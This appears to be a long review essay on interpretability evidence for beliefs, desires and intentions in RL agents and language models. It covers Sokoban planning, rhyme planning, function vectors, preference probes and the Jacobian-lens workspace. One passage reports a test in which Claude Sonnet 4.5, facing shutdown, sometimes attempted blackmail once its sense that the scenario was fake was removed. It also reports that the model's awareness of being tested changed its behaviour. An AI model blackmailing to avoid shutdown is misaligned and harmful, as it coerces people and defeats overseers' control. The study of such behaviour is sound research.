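The experiments do not show a state that makes the maze agent want one thing rather than another. Unlike the Othello network, the agent has two competing attractions, and the layout of the maze affects which one wins, but each could be a tendency fixed in the agent's weights. A defender of the desire reading could say that such a tendency is itself a desire. This reply also came up for the Othello network, and the same objection applies, because nothing the agent encounters can change a tendency fixed in its weights.

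### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled area. It can push a box but not pull it, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of how the boxes move. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it keeps a memory from one move to the next.

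The memory contains 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Giving a probe the numbers for neighbouring squares as well barely improved its predictions, so the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

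To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers made 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates, along with those for random vectors of similar length.

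| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The rates for the random vectors varied widely between sets, but they show that disturbing the short route can be enough to make the agent take the long one.

These levels were simple and built for the test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on 24,000 positions from hard levels in a standard collection. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Using the probe to edit the network's memory changed the move as intended 49.3 percent of the time on average. The rate was 82.5 percent when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success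 if any worked without obviously ruining the puzzle.

The network also benefits from extra time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, and the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behavior increasingly well over those steps. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percent. The agent also gains time by walking in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75 percent of these early loops.

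### Reading the algorithm

A follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found without using probes that individual channels hold the plan. For example, a channel for "box moves right" is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry parts of routes. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent, and to a random 37 of the 59 by 41.3 percent. Edits to the box channels produced an intended alternative move in 86.3 percent of 10,000 moves.

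The network builds a route from both ends. Filters that respond to the image start short paths at the boxes and the targets, and other filters extend them one square at a time until they meet. A wall produces negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it, so another route can replace it. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

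This is good evidence for a state that fills the role of an intention. The plan is distinct from the desire, because the agent can keep the same goal when its plan changes. When the 2024 study forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, so something other than the plan kept the agent working towards the targets.

The 2024 study came closest to testing directly for a state that selects a target. One of its probes predicted which target the agent would fill next, but not very accurately. Editing the agent's memory along that probe changed its behaviour as intended only 4.6 percent of the time, or 13.2 percent when any alternative counted. There may be no state that selects a target, or the edit may have been too narrow, since it changed one square while the rest of the board still held the old route. The researchers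 consider this second explanation.

The later analysis suggests that a better edit would still not reveal a desire. Eight of the channels mainly record where the targets are and help stop paths from running past them. But the filters that start paths at a target also respond directly to the image, so editing those eight channels would change only part of the mechanism. Editing the rest as well would presumably make the plan lead to the new location, which would raise the same problem as with the cheese. A target is worth reaching because of how the filters treat it, and the filters are weights, which stay the same from game to game.

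The agent's preference for short routes shows how a goal can affect behaviour without any state representing it. Training penalised the agent 0.1 points for every step, and it usually takes the shorter of two routes. But the 2025 study found no representation of a route's length. The agent tends to choose shorter paths because they connect first. When the researchers set the agent's memory to contain a path of 13 squares and a path of 7, each two squares short of connecting, the agent took the longer one, whose activations were stronger when they reached the target.

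The two studies, which share several authors, differ on whether the network compares plans by value. In 2024, the researchers searched for a measure of how good each plan was, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not compare plans this way. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the strength of activation along a path works like a value because it decides which path wins. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. Both descriptions could be right if the same numbers represent the route and its value. Changing how much the agent values a route would then also change the plan, and belief, desire and intention would not be separate states in this network.

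The planning results have held up well in similar settings. The 2025 study found route channels and extension filters in four more networks of the same design with different random starting points. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a network without memory, although the 2024 study found that a network without memory can't improve its plan by waiting. The signal fades along long paths, so the network in the 2024 study failed on a zigzag level once the board reached 16 × 16 squares. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 × 25. The evidence for the maze agent is narrower. Mini and colleagues found that distances had mostly similar effects on the choices of networks trained with other cheese regions, but they edited channels in only one network.

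### Separating a goal from a location

To tell a desire from a location and a habit, researchers would need an agent whose goal can vary while the world stays the same. Suppose they trained a maze agent with two objects, a cheese and a key, and the colour of the border showed which one earned the reward. The network would then have to represent where both objects are and, separately, which one counts. The researchers could make three edits:

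| Edit | If the cheese channels record a place | If the cheese channels are a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese activity while the border calls for cheese | The agent goes to the new place | The agent goes to the new place |
| Move the cheese activity while the border calls for the key | The agent still goes to the key | The agent goes to the new place |
| Swap whatever represents the border's colour | The agent goes to the other object, wherever it is | The agent's route hardly changes |

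The existing experiments correspond to the first row, where the predictions are the same. The third row describes a state that could be a desire. If probes still found the cheese and the key in their old places after the swap, the edit would have changed the goal without changing the agent's representation of the world.

Even with this result, the colour might only be switching between two habits, one for each object. To rule this out, the researchers could test whether a new goal also leads the agent to the means of reaching it. They could put the key in the open and the cheese behind a door that opens when the agent steps on a plate. Changing the goal state from "key" to "cheese" should then send the agent to the plate first. If the agent had learned what the plate does while fetching keys and had never used it to reach cheese, a stored habit of walking to the plate for cheese could not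 explain the detour.

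## Planned words, tasks and preferences in language models

The maze and Sokoban agents each learned a single task, and their weights determined what they pursued. A language model gets its task from the prompt, so its activations must carry some record of what to do, and that record changes from one text to the next. Researchers have proposed several such states as desires or intentions: a word the model is preparing to write, a task it has picked up from examples, and a score for how much it prefers one option to another. Each should pass the retargeting test, which requires that changing the goal leave the model's information about the situation unchanged. A desire should also last until the model can act on it, compete with other desires, and lead to different actions when beliefs change.

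### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a replacement for its feed-forward layers that produces roughly the same output using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They could then trace which features led to a particular word.

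Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "it" had activated features for that rhyme, which activated the two candidate words. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

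The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and only the change at the line break affected the last word. The words leading up to the last one also changed. The "rabbit" features promote comparisons such as "like a", and when they were suppressed the model wrote lines that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote a line about the path of a lone white rabbit.

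This is a cleaner retargeting than the cheese edit because information in the network flows only forwards through the text, so a change at the line break can't alter the activations over the first line. The edit changed the ending but left the model's record of the earlier words intact, and the rest of the line adjusted to fit the new ending, as means adjust to an end.

But the injected word also broke the rhyme, since neither "rabbit" nor "green" rhymes with "light". Someone who wanted to mention a rabbit and to rhyme would try to do both, or would give up the less important aim. The injection may have been too strong to allow such a compromise. In the unedited model, the need for a rhyme determines the word, much as the Sokoban agent's goal determines its route. The planned word is therefore closer to an intention than to a desire, and the edits did not change whatever makes the model try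 to rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. Their features may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the carrot couplet on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered the model along the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. At sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like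 a ferocious mouse", though the steering worked only about half the time. This is a weaker test of retargeting than the original because replacing "carrots" changed the information about the first line at the line break along with the plan.

### How many models plan a rhyme

A state can cause a later word without affecting the words that lead up to it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the term forward planning for a state's effect on the later word. Backward planning requires the state also to cause the words that prepare for the target. Under the paper's definition, a model plans only if it does both.

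The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple case of backward planning. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an". Features for the upcoming noun were active before the article, and removing them made "an" less likely.

The same models did much less planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthened those for a rhyme from another couplet. After this steering, the larger models ended on the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for ordinary rhymes without steering. But the steered line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. This may be because, in most of the circuits, the ending had little influence on much of the line, and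 near the end the model's attention heads copied the rhyme sound from the first line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about planning in 23 open models. They steered from one rhyme to another by taking the average activation over lines with the new rhyme, subtracting the average over lines with the old one, and multiplying the difference by 1.5. Adding this vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in nearly all the models. After a line about a house of reddish brick, Gemma2 9B wrote that the house stood for years, "enduring every trick". With steering towards "-ain", the most likely ending was "sun and rain".

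They then deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model choose the final word again. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line had made that rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen's test left the first line in place, so the model could recover a rhyme from it, which makes a weak contribution from the second line hard to detect. The two studies are therefore compatible if most models choose earlier words that make the rhyme a little more likely.

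Steering at the last word of the first line has a further ambiguity, which also affected the maze experiments. The activations there encode how the line ends, so changing them may alter the model's representation of the first line. A fixed tendency to rhyme would then produce a different rhyme without any change of aim. A plan at the line break is a better candidate for an aim, but few models seem to have one. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect of steering there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

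In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) got much the same result by swapping whole activation states between poems with different rhymes. In Gemma-3-27B, a swap at the rhyme word worked in the early layers. Around layer 30 the effect moved to the line break, where a swap redirected up to 63 percent of the rhymes. They used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40 to 90 percent between them. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could also read the coming rhyme at the line break, but swapping that state had almost no effect. The readable rhyme in those models is like Lewis's "power on" light, a sign of the coming word that does little to produce it. Llama is larger than Gemma, so size alone does not produce a plan.

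In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) detected no plan at the line break in the small models tested. Injecting a word there while Gemma 2 2B composed the next line made that word the first in the line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the whole state at the line break, in every layer, with one from a poem that differed only in the preceding rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. The two states were measurably different, so the line break did carry information about the preceding rhyme word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the result from Claude generalises, not as a refutation of it.

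A model may plan differently for different goals. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads account for most of the effect of steering a rhyme, but they contribute little when the model prepares the answer to a question, where another head matters more. Hanna and Ameisen also describe planning abilities as piecemeal, though they see a recurring pattern in which features for a planned word activate features that lead up to it. Several mechanisms may share this pattern without there being a single state that can represent any goal.

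### Tasks carried by a vector

A model can also pick up a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it will probably write "late", although nothing in the prompt names the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task. They looked for these heads by intervening on each one and measuring its effect on the answers. The function vector for a task t is then

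v = sum, over the chosen heads, of each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate t

Adding a function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples makes the model perform the corresponding task on the word in the prompt. The vectors also work in ordinary prose, and adding two of them sometimes produces a combined task. They partly encode what kind of answer to expect, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone could not replace the vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies function vectors in GPT-J with a different method, choosing the heads whose output on task prompts differs most from their average on ordinary text. This makes it less likely that the vectors are an artefact of the original search.

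Lindsey and colleagues in effect ran a retargeting test on a similar state in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found features for the operation (opposite), the word it applies to (small) and the language. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in all three languages. Replacing the "small" features with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot".

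This resembles swapping D and B separately in the causal model of the belief role and getting the right A each time, since the operation and the input can each be changed while the other stays the same. However, the synonym edit took effect only at about four times the natural strength, so other parts of the model may also represent the task.

A function vector is still unlike an ordinary desire. It specifies a rule for turning an input into an output, and the output usually comes next, so the experiments don't test whether the model would look for means to produce it. The vector also doesn't seem to last the way a person's intention to post a letter tomorrow does. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors at different tokens of prompts with examples, and found that those that could transfer the task tended to appear only at key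 tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. The network seems to form the state when it needs it, from examples that remain in the text.

### Iwan Williams's criteria for intentions

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams of the University of Copenhagen asks whether any representations in language models resemble intentions, as distinct from beliefs. He also discusses this work in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. He considers five features, and the table compares the evidence above with each one.

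| Feature of an intention | Planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function: it serves to bring something about, not to record it | Yes: adding "rabbit" usually produces a line ending in "rabbit" | Yes: adding it makes the model perform the task |
| Distant outcomes: it concerns more than the next step | Yes, up to a line ahead | Usually not |
| Abstraction: it leaves details open | Partly: it fixes the last word and leaves the others open | Yes: it applies to many inputs |
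| Commitment: it settles what to do and resists reconsideration | Doubtful: two candidate words are active at once | Doubtful: the network forms it when needed |
| Planning: it leads to suitable means | Yes: the wording of the line leads up to it | Not shown |

Commitment is the hardest to judge. A person can want two incompatible things but can't sensibly intend both, so "rabbit" and "habit" together look more like options under consideration than a settled intention. The state persists because the activations at the line break can't change while the model writes the line, but the same is true of activations at all earlier tokens. Commitment would depend on whether later computations keep using the state despite obstacles. If a researcher supplied the opening "His hunger was a powerful", a model that sensibly intended to say "rabbit" might switch to "habit", but a minor change such as replacing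 "hunger" with "appetite" should not make it switch.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general method used here, which is to take a candidate state and check how far it has the features and functions typical of an attitude. The paper argues that interpretability also needs evidence from behaviour. The rhyme shows why, because its state has most of the features on Williams's list but governs only one line of verse, and the list doesn't measure how narrow that is. The list is also for intentions, so a state could have all five features and still not be a desire. A desire supplies the reason for forming one plan and abandoning another.

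### Preferences on a single scale

A state that worked like a utility function would let a model compare unrelated goals. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looks for one in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers offered a model two tasks at a time, in random order, and recorded which it chose to do. They then found the utilities, one number per task, that best explained the choices.

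In a common version of this calculation, the probability of choosing task i over task j is

σ(μᵢ − μⱼ)

where μ is a task's utility and σ is the same squeezing function as in a linear probe. Suppose that a model prefers writing a poem to fixing a spreadsheet 88 percent of the time, and fixing the spreadsheet to drafting an insult 73 percent of the time. These invented figures correspond to utility gaps of 2 and 1. The gap between the poem and the insult should therefore be 3, and the model should choose the poem 95 percent of the time. If the third figure comes out near 50 percent, no single scale explains the choices.

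The researchers trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the end of each task description, and checked it on different tasks from a separate run. They then tested whether the probe's output for a task changed when the model's evaluation of that task changed, and whether steering along the probe's direction changed the model's choices. They conclude that the direction is an evaluative representation.

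This is a better candidate for desire than a planned word or a function vector, because it covers many outcomes at once. One direction for the value of any task would be the counterpart of one direction for the truth of any statement, and would fit Lewis's idea of a single state that relates a person to many propositions. It also differs from the value function of Okcu and colleagues, which they fitted to an agent's moves rather than read from the network.

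A shared scale makes trade-offs possible, but a higher reading could still reflect something simpler than preference. The tasks a model tends to choose may be familiar, harmless or easy, and a direction that represented ease would predict its choices just as well. Steering might also make the model more likely to name an option without changing that option's value. Separating these possibilities requires changing the model's beliefs about the consequences of choosing. Suppose steering makes the model choose a poem over a spreadsheet, and the prompt then says that a program will carry out whichever task the model rejects. The model should now pick the spreadsheet if steering raised the poem's value, but still pick the poem if steering only made that answer more likely.

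These preferences also depend on the persona the model adopts, which complicated the search for beliefs too. The scale for weighing options could belong to the model while the character determines where each option falls on it, much as an actor can use their own ability to weigh options when playing a part. Whether such a preference counts as a desire depends on whether it outlasts the persona. One that disappears with the character may still play the role of a desire during a conversation.

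### Decoding an agent's goal

Okcu and colleagues used the grid world that Arghal and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Arghal and colleagues recorded the same model's activations at the last few tokens before and after its reasoning. They trained linear and non-linear probes to predict whether a given pair of coordinates held the agent, the goal, a wall, an open square, or padding beyond the edge. They then took the most probable prediction for each square to map the grid as the activations represented it. The probes located the agent and the goal less accurately on larger grids.

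A probe that finds the goal square detects only the square's location, which also seems to be all that the cheese channels record. "Goal" describes a kind of square in the grid, like "wall". An agent that had to avoid the goal square would need to represent its position just as accurately, so a probe could find the square equally well whether the agent was seeking or avoiding it.

The version with a key and a locked door is closer to the structure of desire, since the agent has to fetch the key to reach the goal. Wanting the key should depend on wanting the goal and believing that the door is locked. If the prompt showed an open door, the agent should stop wanting the key but still want the goal. Replacing the model's internal state for the locked door with its state for an open one, while leaving the prompt unchanged, should have the same effect if a single belief guides the choice. A probe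 for the key's position can't show any of this, because the key is in the same place whether the door is locked or open.

In Okcu and colleagues' set-up, the model also receives no record of its earlier positions or moves. No activation can carry a goal from one move to the next, so the network has to re-form any goal state it has at every step, and only the text of the task persists throughout the journey.

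## Representations that many processes in a model can use

A planned rhyme shapes one line of verse, and a function vector specifies one operation. A belief has to be available for reports, inferences and choices alike. Global workspace theory describes a similar arrangement in the brain, where many specialised processes run in parallel and a small part of their information enters a shared workspace that the others can use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether it would involve subjective experience, a question that two of the neuroscientists behind the theory take up in a commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

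### Finding the concepts a model is ready to name

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activations at one position in a middle layer. The change spreads through the later layers and alters the scores of possible next words, both at that position and at later ones. For small changes the relation is nearly linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. In any single text, this matrix also reflects what that text happens to do with the activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 texts:

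J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the average is over texts, positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction in layer ℓ for each token in the vocabulary. Moving along the direction for "spider" is, on average, the fastest way to raise that token's score at position t or later.

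Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Applied to an activation, it ranks the words the model is ready to use, including words it is not about to use. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points in activation space that a small number of these directions can reach when each contributes a positive amount. They usually allow at most 25 directions, which is about the number active at any one time. The J-space isn't an ordinary subspace, because there are more tokens than dimensions, so all the directions together can reach every point. The J-space component of the activations never accounts for more than 10 percent of their variation. It carries meaningful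 content from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network. Before that the readings are mostly noise, and after it they predict the next word.

### Swapping one concept for another

To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers measure how much of each direction an activation contains and swap the two amounts. In an invented example, an activation with 3.0 of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would end up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3.0 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same. Unlike an interchange intervention, the edit doesn't use activations from a second text. After the swap, the model gave the number of legs as 6 instead of 8.

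They first tested what the model reports. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, the model said "Soccer", but after a swap it said "Rugby". This result comes partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The tests of reasoning are more informative. On 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider, swapping the unstated middle concept made the model's first choice the answer that matched the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

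The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the model would not be reasoning from the spider. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly. Swaps of the middle concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

They also built a representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts about that concept, and split it into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only about 6 to 15 percent of the variation. They then repeated the swaps with each part.

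| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five reports | New answer first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space content held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The rest of the representation therefore does have some effect on reasoning, but mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

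### One edit, several uses

The closest test of the common-occupant hypothesis here uses questions that use the same item in different ways, such as questions about the capital, main language and continent of France. The researchers made the same swap from "France" to "China" in each prompt, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swapping countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words never worked. Most failures came where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. For number words, this could mean that the model works with small numbers elsewhere or that the lens has the wrong directions for them.

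The country result also meets part of the requirement that one swap control several outputs. The experiment used four questions for each of 12 pairs of countries, and six of the 48 tests failed. Those failures affected at most six pairs, so the swap changed all four answers for at least half of the pairs.

The network's weights also suggest that these representations are widely used. Feed-forward layers amplify the J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies J-space content from one token to another. In a separate test, the researchers added a concept to the activations over the user's message and asked the model whether it had noticed an inserted thought. Removing 1 percent of the heads in the relevant layers cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09. In ordinary text, the same removal changed the most likely next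 word at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent when random heads were removed.

Two experiments extend the effect to choices. In one, the model had last chosen A and was told that the outcome had made it either happy or sad. The lens showed "repeat" in the first case and "switch" in the second, and swapping the two reversed the model's next choice. But "repeat" is a plan, so it is more like an intention than a belief. The researchers did not edit the belief that A had turned out well, which would come one step earlier.

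The other experiment comes closer to showing the whole belief role. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. So the text produces a state that affects what the model says about its situation and, occasionally, what it does. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its view of the scenario often made no difference to the decision. The removal may also have left the model unable even to consider that a scenario is fake, which a person who stops believing this can still do.

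### What the model does without the J-space

Some uses of the same information bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. The model said the language was French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still have relied on the Spanish text before it.

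A test with line lengths removes this doubt, because the swap covered the whole prompt. The model read text broken into lines of about 46 characters. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When the model only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap did not change where it broke the line. The model evidently represents the line's length in two forms, one for answering questions and one for formatting. These resemble B₁ and B₂ in the scattered-roles model.

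A defender of a common occupant could reply that folk psychology doesn't trace every skill to a belief. For example, people keep to the right side of a corridor without consulting a belief about corridors. This reply is reasonable for line breaks, but it would be much weaker if a model's deliberate choices, such as which route to recommend, also bypassed the J-space.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active directions at each token in a band of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a text almost as well as before. Its performance on translation, summarising, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of the unedited Haiku 4.5, and with the strongest removal its accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly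 zero. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

### Flags and capitals

Gurnee and colleagues ran these experiments on Anthropic's own models but released their code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model. Huang and Wang's *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies the method much more extensively to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In their main test, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B an image of a national flag and asked it to name either the country or its capital.

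A concept that comes from an image has no corresponding word in the input, so Huang and Wang expected it to be spread over more directions. For images of flags, they compared the direction for the country's name alone with two larger sets. One added directions for other forms of the name, such as "Canadian". The other contained the directions that best reconstructed the difference between the flag's activations and those for other flags, which for Canada included the direction for "maple".

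They also compared ways of making the edit. Replacing the chosen part of the activations with the same part from a run on another flag redirected nearly every answer about the country, whichever set of directions they used. Answers about the capital, which require one more inference, were harder to change. With the name directions alone, Gurnee and colleagues' swap from Canada to Australia left the answer at "Ottawa", but replacing 25 reconstructed directions changed it to "Canberra". Five reconstructed directions per country redirected nearly every answer about the capital, while the largest set of word forms, with about eight, redirected fewer than half. A third kind of edit, which removed the old concept and added an average direction for the new one, became less reliable as the set grew.

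The dependence on the edit has two possible explanations. Larger sets may capture the concept more completely, as Huang and Wang think. Alternatively, the replacement values may contain traces of "Canberra", because they come from a run in which the model was already answering the capital question for Australia. Huang and Wang excluded the capitals' names when they chose the directions, but the remaining directions could still overlap with those for the names. They also tested seven questions about each country, including its currency and internet domain. The same directions redirected most of the answers, though least reliably for telephone codes, which partly addresses this concern.

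Huang and Wang also tested whether the model needs these directions. They replaced the flag with a plain grey image, which made the model answer wrongly, and then restored only the country's part of the activations. With 35 directions, this recovered the right capital in about 85 percent of cases. But in just 15 percent of cases, this part both restored the answer and was necessary for it when the flag was present. In most of the other cases, the model could still find the capital without it. Across nine models from three families, the larger models in each family needed the country directions less often.

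### In mind, but not held true

The common-occupant hypothesis requires wide availability, but that isn't enough for belief. A detective can describe the idea that the butler did it, draw conclusions from it and plan a way to test it without accepting it. Similarly, the swap from "France" to "China" shows wide availability but not belief, because it changed which country the model was answering about, not what the model held true of France.

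In Gurnee and colleagues' own experiments, concepts entered the J-space easily. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. In two of their three tasks, mentioning a concept was enough to put it in the J-space in most trials, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. After the model read "shark" at the start of a list, the lens also showed "whale" and "submarine".

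Another experiment compares imagining something with encountering it. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine it was Python. The word "python" became much more active in the lens. They also trained a probe on the difference between real examples of the two languages and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction to imagine Python hardly moved this probe, but real Python code moved it strongly. The same pattern held for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. On average, real examples shifted the probes by three to six standard deviations, and instructions shifted them by no more than about one.

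This suggests that the model's record of what the code actually is lies outside the J-space. However, the probe may respond to characters such as braces and semicolons, in which case the state it reads would be closer to perception than to belief. The experiment measured only activations, so it doesn't show which of the two states would guide the model if someone asked it to run the code.

A concept can also be in the J-space without the model wanting it. Just before the model replied in the email scenario, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the unedited model never attempted blackmail in the 180 runs. Other concepts seem to work more like motives. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to explain its principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask. In later tests nobody asked, yet its average score for dishonest reporting fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from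 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the J-space. Removing them raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not affect the original model. Both "murder" and "honestly" were available in the J-space, so something besides availability must determine which concepts the model acts on.

The lens may be too crude to show what that is. Gurnee and colleagues note that it reads the workspace as an unordered collection of words. It could show "bridge", "ferry" and "closed" as active without showing whether the bridge or the ferry is closed. Belief dominance, which decoded only names, had the same problem.

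### Separating the thought from the belief

To test for belief, a researcher would need two prompts that evoke the same thought, one presenting it as fact and the other as something to imagine. One could quote a city notice that the bridge is closed. The other could say that the bridge is open and ask the model to imagine it closed while it plans. The researcher would keep only pairs in which "bridge" and "closed" are equally active in the lens, and ask after each prompt whether the bus will run and which route to take. A model that understands the prompts should recommend the ferry after the notice and the bridge after the request to imagine.

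The thought is the same under both prompts, so some other state has to explain the different answers. A researcher could look for that state by copying activations from the notice prompt into the imagining prompt, first only the J-space part and then only the rest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words in the J-space might label other representations as fake or imagined. If so, the first copy should change the answers. If the state that marks a thought as accepted lies outside the J-space, as the Python test suggests, the second copy should change them, even with the J-space held fixed.

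If the same state underlies both the bus answer and the route, copying it once would have to change both. Of the claims in the prompts, the copy would also have to change only whether the model treats the one about the bridge as fact. To test this, both prompts could ask the model only to imagine a second claim, that the museum is free on Sundays. If the copy made the model treat free entry as a fact too, the researcher would have found a general switch from imagining to asserting, not a belief about the bridge.

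## Backup components that take over when one is removed

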